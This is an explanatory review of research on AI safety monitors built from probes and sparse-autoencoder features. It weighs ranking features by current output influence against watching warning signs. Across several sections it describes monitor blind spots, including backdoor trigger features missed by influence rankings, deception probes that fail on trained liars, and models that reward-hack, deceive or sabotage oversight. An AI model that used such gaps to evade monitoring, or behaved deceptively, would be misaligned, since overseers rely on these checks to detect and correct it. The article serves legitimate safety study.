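# Should safety monitors ignore internal features that barely affect current outputs?

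## What a monitor reads inside a model, and how influence on the output is measured

A safety monitor reads a language model's internal activations, in everyday use or during an audit, and flags signs of dangerous behaviour. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. They interest safety researchers because an output can look harmless while the activations behind it carry information that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers can now identify millions of separate properties in the activations of one large model, too many for a monitor to usefully flag them all, so someone has to choose which ones to monitor. One possible rule is to keep only the properties that change what the model is currently writing. Judging that rule requires knowing where the properties are located in the model and how researchers measure a change in the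 output.

### From text to activations and back

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, their account of a browser tool for looking inside models, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in the model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms what is already at the position. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector at any depth is a running sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum (without the normalisation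 steps) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself and $h_\ell$ the vector after layer $\ell$. This running sum is the residual stream. Monitors usually look there, since later layers work from whatever earlier ones have added to it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model takes one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Strictly, then, the model's output on a given input is a probability distribution over the next token.

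A researcher can apply the unembedding early, to the residual stream at a middle layer. This method, called the logit lens, gives a ranked list of the tokens closest to the unfinished vector. The list often looks unrelated to the text in early layers and settles on the final answer in later ones. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that tops the list at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear near the top.

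### Features, dictionaries and probes

A single coordinate of the residual stream tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it is a poor unit to monitor. Researchers instead use features, which are directions in the activations that represent a property or concept. Each feature is active to a measurable degree on each input. Models seem to use far more features than their vectors have coordinates, which is possible if the directions are only nearly at right angles, though Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large models.

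A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without any prior list of what to find. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly it fires on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total amount of firing, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. On average fewer than 300 features fired on a token. Many had a plain meaning, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and some bore on safety: security holes in code, deception, secrecy. The dictionaries were far from complete, however. They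 accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and although Sonnet can list every London borough, the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. A monitor that relies on an SAE can watch only what the SAE has found.

A probe is trained to detect a property chosen in advance. The researcher collects labelled examples, records the model's activations at one layer and fits a simple classifier to them. The classifier is usually linear, with a score of $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ is a learned direction. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before the model answers. The probe adds very little computation because the model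 already computes the activations. This work contributed to probes that Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

Reports on such detectors often give two numbers, AUROC and F1. AUROC is the chance that a random dangerous example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of dangerous cases that set off an alarm). Unlike F1, AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly at a particular threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's results. Its AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold chosen to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of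 the 38 dangerous cases. The sample was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

### Measuring influence

The current influence of a feature is how much the output on the present input changes when somebody removes or alters the feature. To compare the two outputs one needs a distance of some kind between probability distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the distribution before the change and $Q$ for the one after it,

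$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. It is zero when nothing has changed, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a sense of scale: if a model divides its probability 90–10 between two tokens and the removal shifts this to 70–30, the divergence is about 0.12 nats, whereas a rise from 0.01% to 1% in the chance of some rare token comes to only about 0.01. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes KL divergence from the unaltered distribution as the typical yardstick for what a model does after researchers have cut parts out of it. Many experiments use something narrower, the gap between the logits of two candidate answers.

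Researchers estimate influence in three ways. Ablation is the direct one. It subtracts the feature's contribution from the residual stream,

$$\tilde h = h - f_i\, d_i$$

and lets the remaining layers run as normal. Whatever those layers would have done with the feature, however indirectly, shows up in the result. The price is one run of the model for every active feature at every position. (The reverse operation is steering, which adds the direction $d_i$ to see whether a behaviour appears.)

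Gradient times activation is the cheap substitute. A single backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla_h M$ of some output score $M$, say the logit gap between two answers, and the estimate for each feature is then

$$f_i \,\left(d_i \cdot \nabla_h M\right)$$

One pass therefore ranks every feature. The ranking uses a linear approximation to a nonlinear function, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the approximation's error to nonlinearity in the downstream layers. In Templeton and colleagues' worked examples, the estimated effects correlated at 0.8 with the true effects of ablation, which is good enough for shortlisting features.

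The direct effect on the logits takes even less compute to measure. Multiplying $f_i d_i$ by the unembedding shows which tokens' logits the feature would raise or lower if there were no later layers. This amounts to applying the logit lens to one feature. Because it ignores what later layers do with the feature, the result for a feature in the middle of a model can differ greatly from the effect measured by ablation.

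In one example from Claude 3 Sonnet, the most active features were mostly not the most influential. The prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and the correct completion was "Sacramento". Ablation showed that features for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the most influential. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, and only three of the ten most active features were among the ten most influential. When the question changed to the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but that matters little here, because the changed question still shows that a feature's influence depends on the input.

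### Four reasons to rank features

People rank features for at least four purposes, and a good criterion for one of them may be a bad one for another.

Influence on the output can be taken into account as early as dictionary training. A standard SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, whether or not the model uses what it reconstructs. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original outputs and its outputs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. The resulting dictionaries explained more of the model's performance with fewer features. They are presumably also less likely to include features that don't affect the output on the training text, and a monitor built on them couldn't track any feature they left out.

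An auditor with limited time has to choose which features in a dictionary to inspect. Templeton and colleagues found their dictionaries too large to inspect in full, and mostly searched by meaning. They fed in prompts on a topic, noted which features fired, and discarded those that also fired on contrasting prompts. They found their unsafe-code feature by fitting a linear classifier to examples of secure and vulnerable code. They also ranked features by estimated influence when they wanted to know how the model had arrived at a particular answer.

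A deployed monitor has to separate dangerous cases from ordinary traffic at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which is a different test from measuring a feature's influence on the output. The Gemini probes are trained on labeled inputs, without any measure of influence. Kramár and colleagues also had the probe pass uncertain cases to a full language model, and the combination did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

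A feature's influence on the output matters most plainly when choosing which features to edit. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates input features, which fire strongly on certain tokens, from output features, which change what the model produces next. A feature for the token "_primary" is a clear example of an input feature. Steering with it did nothing useful, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better.

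An editor has to care about effects, then, and the disagreement over monitors is really about the auditor's reading list and the alarm.

### Active, influential, both or neither

Whether a feature is firing now and whether it can move the output now are separate questions, and each of the four combinations occurs.

| | Large effect on the present output | Little effect on the present output |
|---|---|---|
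| **Active now** | The California feature, when the answer is "Sacramento" | Most of the ten strongest-firing features on the same prompt, seven of which fall outside the top ten by ablation |
| **Inactive now** | The unsafe-code feature during a harmless programming task: forcing it on produces a security hole | The "_primary" feature on text without that token: adding it fails to steer the output in any meaningful way |

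When a feature is inactive, as in the bottom row, $f_i$ is zero, so ablation and gradient times activation both return zero whatever the feature could do if active. Only an intervention that switches the feature on can distinguish the two cells in that row. Templeton and colleagues forced the unsafe-code feature to five times its highest observed activation while Claude was writing a short, harmless C program, and the resulting program contained a buffer overflow. This result is evidence of what the feature can do at a strength it may never reach by itself.

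A monitor can easily read a feature in the top right cell, because the feature is firing. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that was told to judge factual statements wrongly. They broke the probe's direction down into SAE features. Of the 16 features best aligned with the probe, only two were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both counts flipped the answer on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 that ranked high only for the probe disturbed the probe's reading far more, but flipped the answer on only 6%. Ablating random features flipped 1%. Part of the gap between 13% and 6% probably comes from features that were hardly firing, since alignment with the probe doesn't depend on how active a feature is. A selection that took activity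 into account flipped 17.6%. Even so, a probe can evidently draw on features that the model's answer barely depends on.

A monitor can't read anything from an inactive feature. Developers can only put the feature on a watch list in advance, so that an alarm is raised if it fires. This matters for backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A feature that fires only on the trigger is inactive on every ordinary input, so its measured effect on those inputs is zero. If developers choose the watch list by ranking features on that measure, they will leave this feature out.

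There are three views on which features a monitor should track. The first is that it should weight features by their current influence, because a feature that does not affect the output does no harm at that moment. The second is that it should watch any feature that reliably indicates a dangerous condition, whatever its current effect. The third is that it should weight features by their potential influence, meaning the effect they could have on outputs, averaged over many other contexts or later moments. The Jacobian lens in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimates roughly this quantity.

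## The case for weighting features by their effect on the output

One argument for weighting features by their current influence is that a model's activations contain a lot of information the model never uses. An alarm built on such information can correctly detect a concept in the activations that has no effect on the model's behavior. Suppose an assistant reads its users' email while a probe monitors its activations for fraud. A user forwards a phishing message and asks what time the meeting mentioned in it begins. The probe fires because the activations contain information about the message's fraudulent content. The assistant answers "three o'clock", and removing the fraud direction from its activations would not have changed that answer. Because dangerous cases are rare, false alarms triggered by the subject of the text could easily outnumber real ones.

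The argument depends on two claims. The first is that models contain readable information that plays no part in what they write. The second is that a monitor's purpose is to catch what the model does, so anything that doesn't affect the output is noise. Researchers have tested the first claim many times but have said much less about the second.

Even if both claims hold, influence weighting won't remove every false alarm. If the user had asked for a summary of the phishing message, the fraud features would have strongly affected the output, because the summary would have had to mention fraud. The weighted monitor would have fired even though the assistant had done nothing wrong.

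### Readable information that the model doesn't use

A probe's accuracy shows that a classifier can extract a property from the activations. Barez and colleagues give several reasons why this may reveal little about how the model works. The probe may have learned a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. A flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by fitting noise. Or the property may be present, but later layers never use it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly describes how a probe for grammatical category can succeed by identifying the word and predicting its usual category. A probe for deception could presumably go wrong in the same way, by learning the vocabulary of deception.

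There is good evidence that models leave readable information unused. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one condition, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer on 74% of those trials, 37 times the chance rate. A monitor that used the probe to predict the model's output would have been wrong on at least 74% of these trials.

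How much a readable feature affects the output also differs from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models represent the broader category that a concept belongs to. The category was linearly readable in all four. In most cases the directions that carried it also had a fair amount of control over the predicted words, but in Qwen3 14B they had little. So a developer can't assume that a direction that affects one model's output will affect another's.

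Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could read from each layer of a vision transformer with what affected its answer. They had trained the model to count up to ten black shapes in an image. Such a model divides the image into patches and keeps one vector for each, plus an extra vector, the CLS token, which it uses to produce its answer. Huang and Chang copied single vectors from the model's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained probes to read the count from the same vectors. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' vectors no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object patches, but copying one patch's vector could transfer the other image's count. Probes could read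 the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the last layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention moves the count from the patches to the CLS token, after which the patches still hold an accurate copy that no later step uses. A developer who placed a probe by accuracy alone might well choose that leftover copy and miss the middle-layer patches that were shaping the answer. But this model counted its test images without error, so a monitor reading the unused copy would still have nearly always reported the count the model was about to give.

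### A truthfulness probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues took the question down to single features. Their truth probe, which read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the prompt instructed the model to answer wrongly. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE in two ways. The probe ranking used the alignment between a feature's direction and the probe's, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The gradient ranking used the average size of

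$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}, \qquad M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$$

which measures how sharply the model's answer responds to a small change in the feature.

The two rankings were only weakly related. They shared 7 of their top 50 features and 22 of their top 200. Chance alone would have put only two or three features in both top-200 lists. The Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.10.

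When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 54 features that ranked high on both lists, instead of 16, the share of flipped answers rose from 13% to 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. They repeated the comparison five times with sets of 16 features and added a set chosen by each feature's contribution to the probe's score, a measure that accounts for how strongly the feature fires.

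| Features ablated (16 in each set) | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Ablating the best-aligned features removed more than twice as much of the activation's length as ablating the shared features but flipped half as many answers, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference. The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

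In the fourth row, the highest-gradient features flipped no more answers than the best-aligned ones, which weakens the case for ranking features by gradient. A likely reason is that this ranking leaves out how strongly a feature fires, so it can favour features that are close to zero on these statements, even if changing them would affect the answer. Gradient times activation, the usual estimate of current influence, does include firing strength, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't rank features by it.

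The top row limits what the study shows about probes. The most effective set came from the probe itself, once its features were weighted by their activity. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, only slightly more than those 16 features did. So this probe was detecting something the model used, but its weights alone did not show which features affected the answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried the method on a probe for reward hacking, here meaning code that passes the visible tests because the answers are written into it. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's score. Ablating SAE features barely changed the probe's predictions, since those features missed most of the signal the probe used. Ranking SAE features by influence can't assign any weight to a signal that the SAE has missed.

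### Why activation records can't settle a feature's effect

Researchers often find features by checking which ones fire when a behaviour occurs, and then steer with them or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that in general no statistic of this kind determines what the intervention will do. Write $F(h)$ for the output as a function of the activation $h$. A record of ordinary prompts gives the value of $F$ only at the activations that occurred. Now take a direction $\zeta$ at right angles to every difference between recorded activations, pick one recorded activation $h_1$, and define

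$$F'(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_1)$$

The functions $F$ and $F'$ agree at every recorded activation, so any correlation, rank test or probe computed from the record gives the same result for both. But an edit that moves the activation by $\Delta$ changes $F'$ by $\zeta \cdot \Delta$ more than it changes $F$. Since $\zeta$ can have any length and either sign, the record is compatible with the edit having any effect, unless the edit stays within the range of variation that the prompts produced. In the experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside that range, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts. A larger record would cover more directions.

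A feature can predict the output without affecting it if it is correlated with a feature that does. Guo and colleagues give the example of an activation with two coordinates that are always equal, and an output that depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but steering along that coordinate has no effect on the output.

Anyone with access to the model can compute the gradient, which supplies the missing information. Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and simple arithmetic. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probes. The probes scored below the 50% expected by chance because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and because they read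 only the last token, where many of the features never fired. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to activation statistics in general, though in a follow-up analysis, probes that averaged over all positions still overstated the effects.

The probes' error in size was even larger. For steering, the gradient estimate was typically only 3–5% of the effect the probe implied. Gradient estimates can also be inaccurate. For most features, the real effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half at five times the feature's highest observed activation, the strength Templeton and colleagues had used to switch on the unsafe-code feature in Claude.

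All of this concerns which features to intervene on, and Guo and colleagues say that discovery scores remain useful for finding candidates. A monitor only reads activations as they occur, so a correlation on ordinary inputs is the right kind of evidence for choosing its features, provided the inputs it encounters resemble those already recorded. The best argument for influence weighting is that the new inputs may differ. An attacker, or just an unfamiliar task, could cause two features that had always moved together to vary separately. In the example above, a monitor on the first coordinate would then go on reporting as before, while the output followed the second. If features that drive the output are more robust to such changes, that is a reason to prefer them in a monitor as well. This argument is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

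### Dictionaries trained on influence

Influence on the output can also determine which features a dictionary contains, as in two projects from 2024. In one, Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's outputs instead of its activations. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an end-to-end SAE needed 28 active features per token, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE with about the same loss of performance.

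The end-to-end SAE reproduced the model's outputs, but the activations in later layers no longer matched the original ones, so the model was probably computing its answers differently. Training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different features, which would be a serious problem for anyone maintaining a watch list. Braun and colleagues therefore added a term that penalises mismatches in the later layers. The resulting dictionary used 37 features per token and was stable across seeds.

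Braun and colleagues also found a clear example of what such training leaves out. At layer 10, an ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 features that all pointed away from one particular direction in the activations. The modified end-to-end SAE had two features in the same region. To test whether the model used this direction, they replaced its value at every position after the first with a value from other text. The output distribution changed by only 0.01 nats. An auditor reading the end-to-end dictionary therefore avoids almost 600 features that barely affect the output. However, this result holds for the web text they tested, and a direction that matters only on some rare input would produce the same result.

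Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, had the opposite worry, that ordinary SAEs neglect features which fire weakly but have a strong effect. Leaving such a feature out costs little in reconstruction error, so training has little reason to include it. In GPT-2, they found, the effect of a given disturbance to the activations could vary by as much as a factor of a thousand depending on its direction. Their gradient SAE modifies a type of SAE that keeps only the $k$ most active features on each token. It ranks the features by

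$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\left|d_i \cdot \nabla L\right|\right)$$

where $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ would fire, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the model's prediction loss, and $\beta$ sets how much influence counts. They used $\beta = 10^5$ because the gradients are tiny. A feature with $z_i = 4$ in a direction that has no effect on the loss scores 4. A feature with $z_i = 1$ in a direction with slope $5 \times 10^{-5}$ scores 6 and takes its place.

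Steering with features from the gradient SAE raised the probability of their associated tokens over five times as much, on average, as steering with features from the ordinary SAE, mostly because fewer of the gradient SAE's features did nothing. Human raters found the two kinds of features about equally interpretable. Influence weighting can add features as well as remove them, which is probably its most attractive property for a monitor. Selecting features by how strongly they fire can easily discard a faint signal that changes the model's decision, which is the kind of signal a monitor most needs to catch.

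Olmo and colleagues point out that a model may be insensitive to small changes around an activation but sensitive to larger ones, so the local gradient would miss the influence. They also report that end-to-end features seem to have less influence than ordinary SAE features, so training features on the output doesn't guarantee that they can change it. A gradient SAE needs a backward pass in use as well as in training, whereas a probe adds almost no computation to the model's own. Since the loss depends on which token comes next, the SAE can select its features only once that token is known.

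### From editing to monitoring

Tiwari, Guo, Olmo and their colleagues are mainly interested in features that can change a model's behaviour, while Braun and colleagues mainly want to explain its performance. None of them argues that a monitor should ignore features with little effect.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, explicitly exempts monitors. Xun studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, at eight points each. Probes could read the correct answer to simple tasks almost perfectly from the earliest of these points, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction was another matter. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and training stage, it had no more effect on the answer than a push in a random direction, and in four of the other five it moved the answer the wrong way. Xun concludes that the results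 support probes as warning sensors and undermine them as controls. (Backdoor detectors can have the same profile.)

The same data can also support weighting features by their effect on the output. Early in training, the largest model's own output separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.52, which is close to guessing, while the probe's AUROC was 0.99. The probe therefore can't be forecasting the model's answers. It is presumably picking up some property of the prompt that identifies the correct answer. If a monitor is meant to predict what the model will do, this is a failure that influence weighting is meant to prevent, and one that can't be detected from the probe's near-perfect score.

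Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, calls for causal tests of features used in monitors. Bal built a small artificial model with known features, trained a good and a poor SAE on it, and matched 22 of the known features to the dictionary entries with the closest directions. In the poor SAE, 17 of the matched entries (77%) never fired when the known feature was present, compared with 2 (9%) in the good one. When Bal counted only very close matches, the figures were 3 of 18 in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. In a published SAE for GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts had an acceptable match, and one of those seven (14%) never fired. Bal calls these entries causally inert, and recommends that anyone who wants to monitor with a feature first confirm that it fires on the condition in question and that ablating it has a specific effect, with a separate test for steering.

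"Inert" here means that an entry doesn't fire at all, unlike the fraud feature in the email example, which fires but changes nothing. A monitor that relied on Bal's inert entries would miss cases and raise no false alarms. In the rerun of the artificial model, all the inert entries came from pairs of features that lie on one axis with opposite signs. The SAE learns a single entry for the axis, and that entry can fire only in the positive direction, so it never responds to the other feature in the pair. Yet when Bal forced these entries in the negative direction, they produced the missing feature with some of the highest steering scores in the audit. A developer who ranked entries by steering effect would have put them near the top of the watch list for features they can't detect.

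Researchers can test more directly whether a monitor relies on the model's computation or on the text by removing the computation that produced the behaviour but keeping the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*. Their monitors had to tell whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's result. Some monitors read activations from the original run. Others read activations from the same model processing a copy: a paraphrase, the same text in a different chat format, or the same conversation under a new system prompt.

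Across all four models, monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on the original run, 0.95 to 0.97 on reformatted text, and 0.87 to 0.91 on paraphrases. Using the original activations raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of the copies. Most of what these monitors detect can therefore be recovered by rereading the text, as one would expect on the influence view, although the text was always reread by the same model, not an outside one. The original activations helped more on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour. In those examples, the two versions have the same subject but lead to different behaviour, so a monitor that tracks only the subject cannot distinguish them.

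## The case for watching features whatever their present effect

If models carry readable information that they don't use, that information can still be worth monitoring. A monitor has to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones, and a sign of danger can do that without causing anything, just as a thermometer detects a fever without causing it.

### Signs and causes

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, compare an internal sign of deception to the "check engine" light in a car. Disconnecting the bulb makes no difference to how the car drives, so a ranking by present effect would put the light at the bottom of the dashboard. The light is useful because it is usually on when something is wrong and off when nothing is. For a feature $i$ with an alarm threshold $\theta$, the corresponding quantity is the likelihood ratio

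$$\frac{P(f_i > \theta \mid \text{danger})}{P(f_i > \theta \mid \text{no danger})}$$

If a feature fires in 80% of dangerous cases and 2% of harmless ones, seeing it fire multiplies the odds of danger by 40, even if removing it would not change the output.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a feature that fires whenever a model deceives could help a detector even if it were only a by-product of the deception. They compare it to stress in human liars, which interrogators can use as a sign of lying even though people can lie without feeling stressed.

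Lying also provides a stronger argument, because whether a statement is a lie depends on more than its wording. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it to be false. They trained a model to assume that its user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. The model used feminine forms when a user asked it to translate a first-person sentence into French, but said it had no information when a user asked about gender directly. Without its assumption about the user, the model would presumably have given the same answer honestly, though its written reasoning, which mentions the user's gender, would have changed. So the information that makes an answer a lie may have no effect on the answer, and a monitor that ranks features by their effect on the answer could discard the information a lie detector most needs.

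The weak point of this argument is reliability. A thermometer works because body heat always expands the liquid in it, and nobody has established such a link for deception in language models. Smith and colleagues expect simple, conditioned kinds of deception to have mechanisms with little in common. In their extreme case, the model is a huge table of stored replies, and no internal pattern would distinguish the lies. Training a model on its outputs also does nothing directly to keep a feature accurate if the output doesn't depend on that feature at all.

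Failing to steer a behaviour with a feature isn't evidence that the feature is a poor sign of that behaviour. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for steering it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception doesn't imply success at controlling it. Xun found a similar gap between detection and control in simpler tasks.

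### A warning missing from the written verdict

Researchers have reported internal warning signs in models with planted backdoors or hidden objectives. Code review is a simpler case. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wiryadi (2026) tested five open-weight models as security reviewers. Wiryadi fitted one linear probe per model to vulnerable Python functions paired with their repaired versions. The pairs covered four types of weakness, and the test used real, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types, including 147 that developers had repaired by changing a single function.

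On those 147 pairs, the probes scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one 61–67% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. When Wiryadi asked the same models for a yes-or-no verdict, they gave the same answer for both versions in 72–97% of pairs, so the verdict usually couldn't show which version was vulnerable.

The probes' lead shrinks when the models' answers are scored by the probability of "yes" instead of the written word. That probability differed between the two versions even when the written word was the same. Ranking pairs by it gave 45–58% correct when the model first reasoned step by step, and as little as 34% when it didn't. The probe beat the step-by-step figure for every model, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of the five. So some information about the vulnerability did reach the output distribution, and since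 Wiryadi didn't ablate the probe's direction, its current influence is unknown. The experiment does show that a model's written verdict can omit a warning that its activations contain.

A deployed monitor's task would also be harder than this one. It would get one function at a time, without the repaired version for comparison, and would need a threshold, which Wiryadi leaves to future work. In preliminary runs on weaknesses found mostly in C and C++ code, the probes did no better than chance.

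Still, this use fits the argument from signs well. The danger lies in the code under review, not in what the reviewing model will do, and the code's safety doesn't depend on whether the probe's direction affects the model's next word.

### A feature that rises before the misbehaviour

Developers would like to detect harmful effects of training before a model misbehaves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where this may be possible. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, leads a model to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after such training and steered with each. The most effective was the "toxic persona"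 feature, which fires on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

They then retrained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share that were bad. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. At 5%, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially in both domains, while the misalignment score was still 0%.

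"Early" here refers to the share of bad data. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to completion on each mixture rather than following the feature through one training run. The model trained on 5% bad examples didn't misbehave in their evaluation, so the alarm was false if judged by that model's answers. It was still a correct warning about the training data, and a developer who acted on it could have cleaned the data before adding more.

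The score of 0% comes from 44 prompts and a strict automatic grader, so it may also partly reflect the grading. Gupta and colleagues graded the same answers from a different retrained model in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. A second result from Wang and colleagues is less open to this doubt. The feature was also more active in a model they had trained to cheat on coding problems. That model also scored 0% on the main evaluation, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight in other tests, so the feature's activity was a sign of a problem that the evaluation had missed.

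However, the toxic persona feature is an awkward example of why monitors should watch features regardless of their effect, because steering shows that it can cause the behaviour. A monitor that weighted features by potential influence would also keep it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open-weight models, and such a monitor would keep those too, since steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Only a ranking by current influence might drop such a feature, and nobody has ablated the toxic persona feature in the 5% models to check.

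Wang and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, because they selected the feature with the help of models that were already misaligned. But when they compared activity on the training examples, without the evaluation prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had risen most. An auditor could plausibly have reviewed 100 features.

### Deception probes and their false alarms

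In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect deception in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained one on factual statements that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, using only activations from before the end of each statement, when it could still turn out true or false. They trained another on role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. The team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

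Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold using the scores of single tokens, but the monitor applies that threshold to the average score of a whole response. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe did worse on models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie. They built 13 of these, including the ones that conceal an assumption about the user's gender, and kept only cases where the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The probe's median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on the trained lies, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe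 still picked up some signal, but its threshold no longer suited the trained models. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The best detector, at 0.82, was a language model that read the written reasoning, though the choice of cases gave it an advantage.

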